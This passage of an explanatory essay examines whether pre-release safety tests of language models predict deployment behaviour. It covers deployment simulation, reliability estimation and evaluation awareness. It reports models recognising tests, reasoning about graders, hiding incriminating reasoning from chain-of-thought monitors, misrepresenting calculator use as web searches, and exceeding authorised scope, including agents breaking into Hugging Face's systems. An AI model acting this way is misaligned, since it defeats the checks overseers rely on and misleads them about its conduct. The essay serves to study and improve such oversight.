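Users of language models adapt too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests a new model by having it answer messages that people sent to an older one. Each test ends after one answer, so it leaves out what the user would have written next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the study's estimates. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat, but less so for a model that people start using for new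 kinds of work.

### When the developer updates the system

A retrained model usually needs new tests, as the calculations with conservative Bayesian inference showed. Developers can also change a language model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

Williams and colleagues compared how much rates of misbehaviour varied while one model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. The variation within one model's service was larger for the typical category of misbehaviour, though not for the categories with the largest changes, where the difference between models was larger. They could not separate the effects of new system prompts from those of changing use. In either case, a rate measured in the week of release may be out of date a few months later.

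A test result can also depend on the safeguards in place and the version of the model tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of how often it helps with dangerous requests in these fields is little evidence of how Mythos would respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those launched, and may differ from the scores published at launch.

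Developers save effort by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and shows no new worrying properties. This argument is reasonable if the tests would have revealed such properties in both models, but weaker if Opus 5 is better at recognising tests.

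### Why a general-purpose model has no fixed profile

The maker of the pedestrian detector decides where the car may drive and can program it not to drive in snow. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text, and its developer does not know in advance what people will ask. A student and a hospital may use the same model for different tasks. Williams and colleagues list several things that change the mix of requests over time, including new applications, world events, newly connected tools and the seasons. An assessor therefore has to choose an operational profile before she can state a failure rate.

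Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make this choice explicit. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. If *θᵢⱼ* is the chance of success in subdomain *j* of domain *i*, then

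*p* = Σ *Wᵢ* Σ *Ωᵢⱼθᵢⱼ* and reliability over *n* tasks = *pⁿ*,

where *Wᵢ* is the domain's share of use and *Ωᵢⱼ* the subdomain's share within its domain.

The method lets results in one subdomain inform the estimate for a related one. It assumes that success rates within a domain cluster around a common mean *μ*, with a strength *ν* that works like a number of imaginary earlier tasks. Suppose *μ* is 0.85 and *ν* is 50. After 9 successes in 10 real tasks, the estimate is

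(9 + 0.85 × 50) / (10 + 50) ≈ 0.86.

After 900 successes in 1,000, the estimate is almost 0.90, because the real tasks far outnumber the imaginary ones. In the full method, the data also update *μ* and *ν*. The assessor can give ranges instead of exact starting values. For instance, she can say that reliability is probably between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations, and the method gives the range of conclusions consistent with that.

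HIP-LLM does not estimate the profile, however. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so in their experiments they set the shares in proportion to the sizes of four benchmarks. This gave reading comprehension 85 per cent of the weight and coding 15 per cent, only because the reading benchmarks contain more questions. They say that such a substitute is not suitable for real deployments, and suggest that assessors could use historical records or reports on user behaviour, such as OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT.

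They then varied the mix of two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from school exams. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of BoolQ and 55.2 per cent of RACE-H correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. The table shows these scores weighted by each of the three mixes.

| Share of RACE-H in the mix | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
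|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models look almost equal when most of the questions come from BoolQ, and far apart when most come from RACE-H. The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-4o's RACE-H score is doubtful, because the paper's table ranks it last of four models while the paper's description of the corresponding graph ranks it second. A model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions if its results differ widely between tasks, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4o's do.

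Reliability defined this way falls quickly over a series of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the four models complete a single task successfully 80 to 87 per cent of the time. If each task starts in a fresh session, the chance of completing ten in a row is only about 11 to 25 per cent. The method excludes long conversations and agents, which carry out many dependent steps with software tools, so it does not yet cover some of the uses where a failure could do the most damage.

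### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of it in 2024 when, during a test to find one sentence in a long text, it remarked that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to check its attention. Needham and colleagues later collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

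Researchers can also look for differences between test prompts and ordinary ones in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity in each of six models, and the classifiers could separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about the difference, but they may not use it.

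A third measure is how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. This was only one run, but it means a developer who checks for evaluation awareness early in training may have to check again at the end.

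Williams and colleagues applied several measures to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Automated monitors searched GPT-5.2's original reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

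| Source of the transcripts | Judged a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

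The near-perfect scores in the second column reflect how recognisable the tests were as much as the model's ability, because its judgements relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The columns also measure different things. On the mathematics problems, the model identified almost every transcript as a test when asked, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving them.

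Newer models mostly show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found the same for Opus 4.8 compared with its recent predecessors, although one measure showed the opposite and Anthropic considered that measure wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

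A low rate of such remarks would not show that a model rarely recognises tests, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information there. The company concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on reading the chain of thought.

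### What recognising a test changes

Recognition matters for a test result only if the model acts on it. Let *a* be the failure rate when the model takes a situation for a test, *b* the rate when it does not, and *r* the share of cases it takes for tests. Then

observed failure rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the share *r* has no effect. Suppose instead that *a* is 1 per 1,000 and *b* is 10 per 1,000, and that the model classifies 99 per cent of tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, roughly the detection rates for GPT-5.2. The failure rate is then about 1.1 per 1,000 in the test but about 9.5 per 1,000 in use. The example exaggerates the problem if the model seldom makes this classification unless asked, as on the mathematics problems.

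Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they believe they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes earlier work in which models moved towards the behaviour they thought their training rewarded once they judged that someone was observing their outputs. But in another study it cites, only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 per cent between how often they complied with requests when they believed they were observed and when they did not. A third study found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on its behaviour. All this work used English, and the paper sets out to repeat it in five Indian languages.

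These findings count against the idea that most models behave better when they are being tested, but they do not rule out differences that matter for safety. In the calculation above, *a* and *b* differ by 0.9 percentage points, so the model would fall below the 1 per cent line, yet it fails almost nine times as often in use as in the test.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give more direct evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that in tests for scheming, a model's explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce its covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment in which researchers suppressed internal signals linked to being tested. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking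 changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older models did without any intervention. Suppressing a signal may disturb other parts of the model, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of what the model would do if it believed it was in use.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in use. A model that takes a scenario for a puzzle might do something it would not do to a real person. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview experiment, awareness and misbehaviour generally rose together across six versions of the intervention. A tester therefore cannot assume that the failure rate in use is higher than the measured one.

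### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can try to make *r* the same in the test as in use instead of estimating *a* and *b*. Williams and colleagues do this with a method called deployment simulation. They draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then count how often the answers break a rule. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access can compare the forecast with the observed rate.

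The simulated conversations look much like real ones to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It mentioned an alignment test in 0.007 per cent of the simulated conversations and metagamed in 0.076 per cent. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A random sample of conversations also largely solves the problem of the missing profile, as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.

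The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the observed rates, although the forecasts used a method that was changed after the release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively. Across 60 comparisons from three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

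For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, were right in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would be.

The exact rates were harder to forecast. A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no more accurate overall. Many of the model's rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple assumption. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each method were equally likely to be closer, the simulation would still be closer in at least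 8 of 11 categories about 11 per cent of the time. The developer also does not know before release which rates will change.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To allow for an error that large, a developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need a forecast below 1 in 21,000.

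To find the main cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to real conversations it had already had with users. The resulting rates should have matched those in use, but they often didn't, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the product. If the test software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed a difference that it suspects was the main source of error.

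Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find unexpected faults. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But this is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

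### Agents and outside evaluators

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the software tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier replies and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions side by side. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when the imitator had none of these aids.

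A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so this judge could hardly tell the sessions apart. A more capable model might still detect differences that the judge missed. OpenAI has since compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This supports the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor on OpenAI's own work, but it does not establish how often Astra will misbehave for customers.

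Outside evaluators can rarely repeat such tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually cannot share private conversations with them. As a public substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to spot large differences, but not to check whether a model meets a strict limit.

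### What evaluators say about their own results

People who test models are cautious about how far their results apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much beyond the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations that the models treat as unobserved.

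Lack of time makes it harder to find out whether a system behaves in use as it did in the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. Under a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. An evaluator with four days can run existing tests, but has little chance to build more realistic ones or investigate whether the model recognised them.

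The same evaluators think the tests are worth running. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, calls the results among the best available evidence about the safety of these models. Mallen says there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task.

Tests can also stop a release even when they cannot show that a model is safe. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. In September 2026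 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The developer did not need an operational profile to make that decision. If a model exceeds its authority in a test, it is capable of doing so, and the developer has a specific fault to investigate. The model might have done it only because it mistook the test for a game. OpenAI could check this by placing similar tasks in replayed coding sessions, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested, and seeing whether the fault persists.
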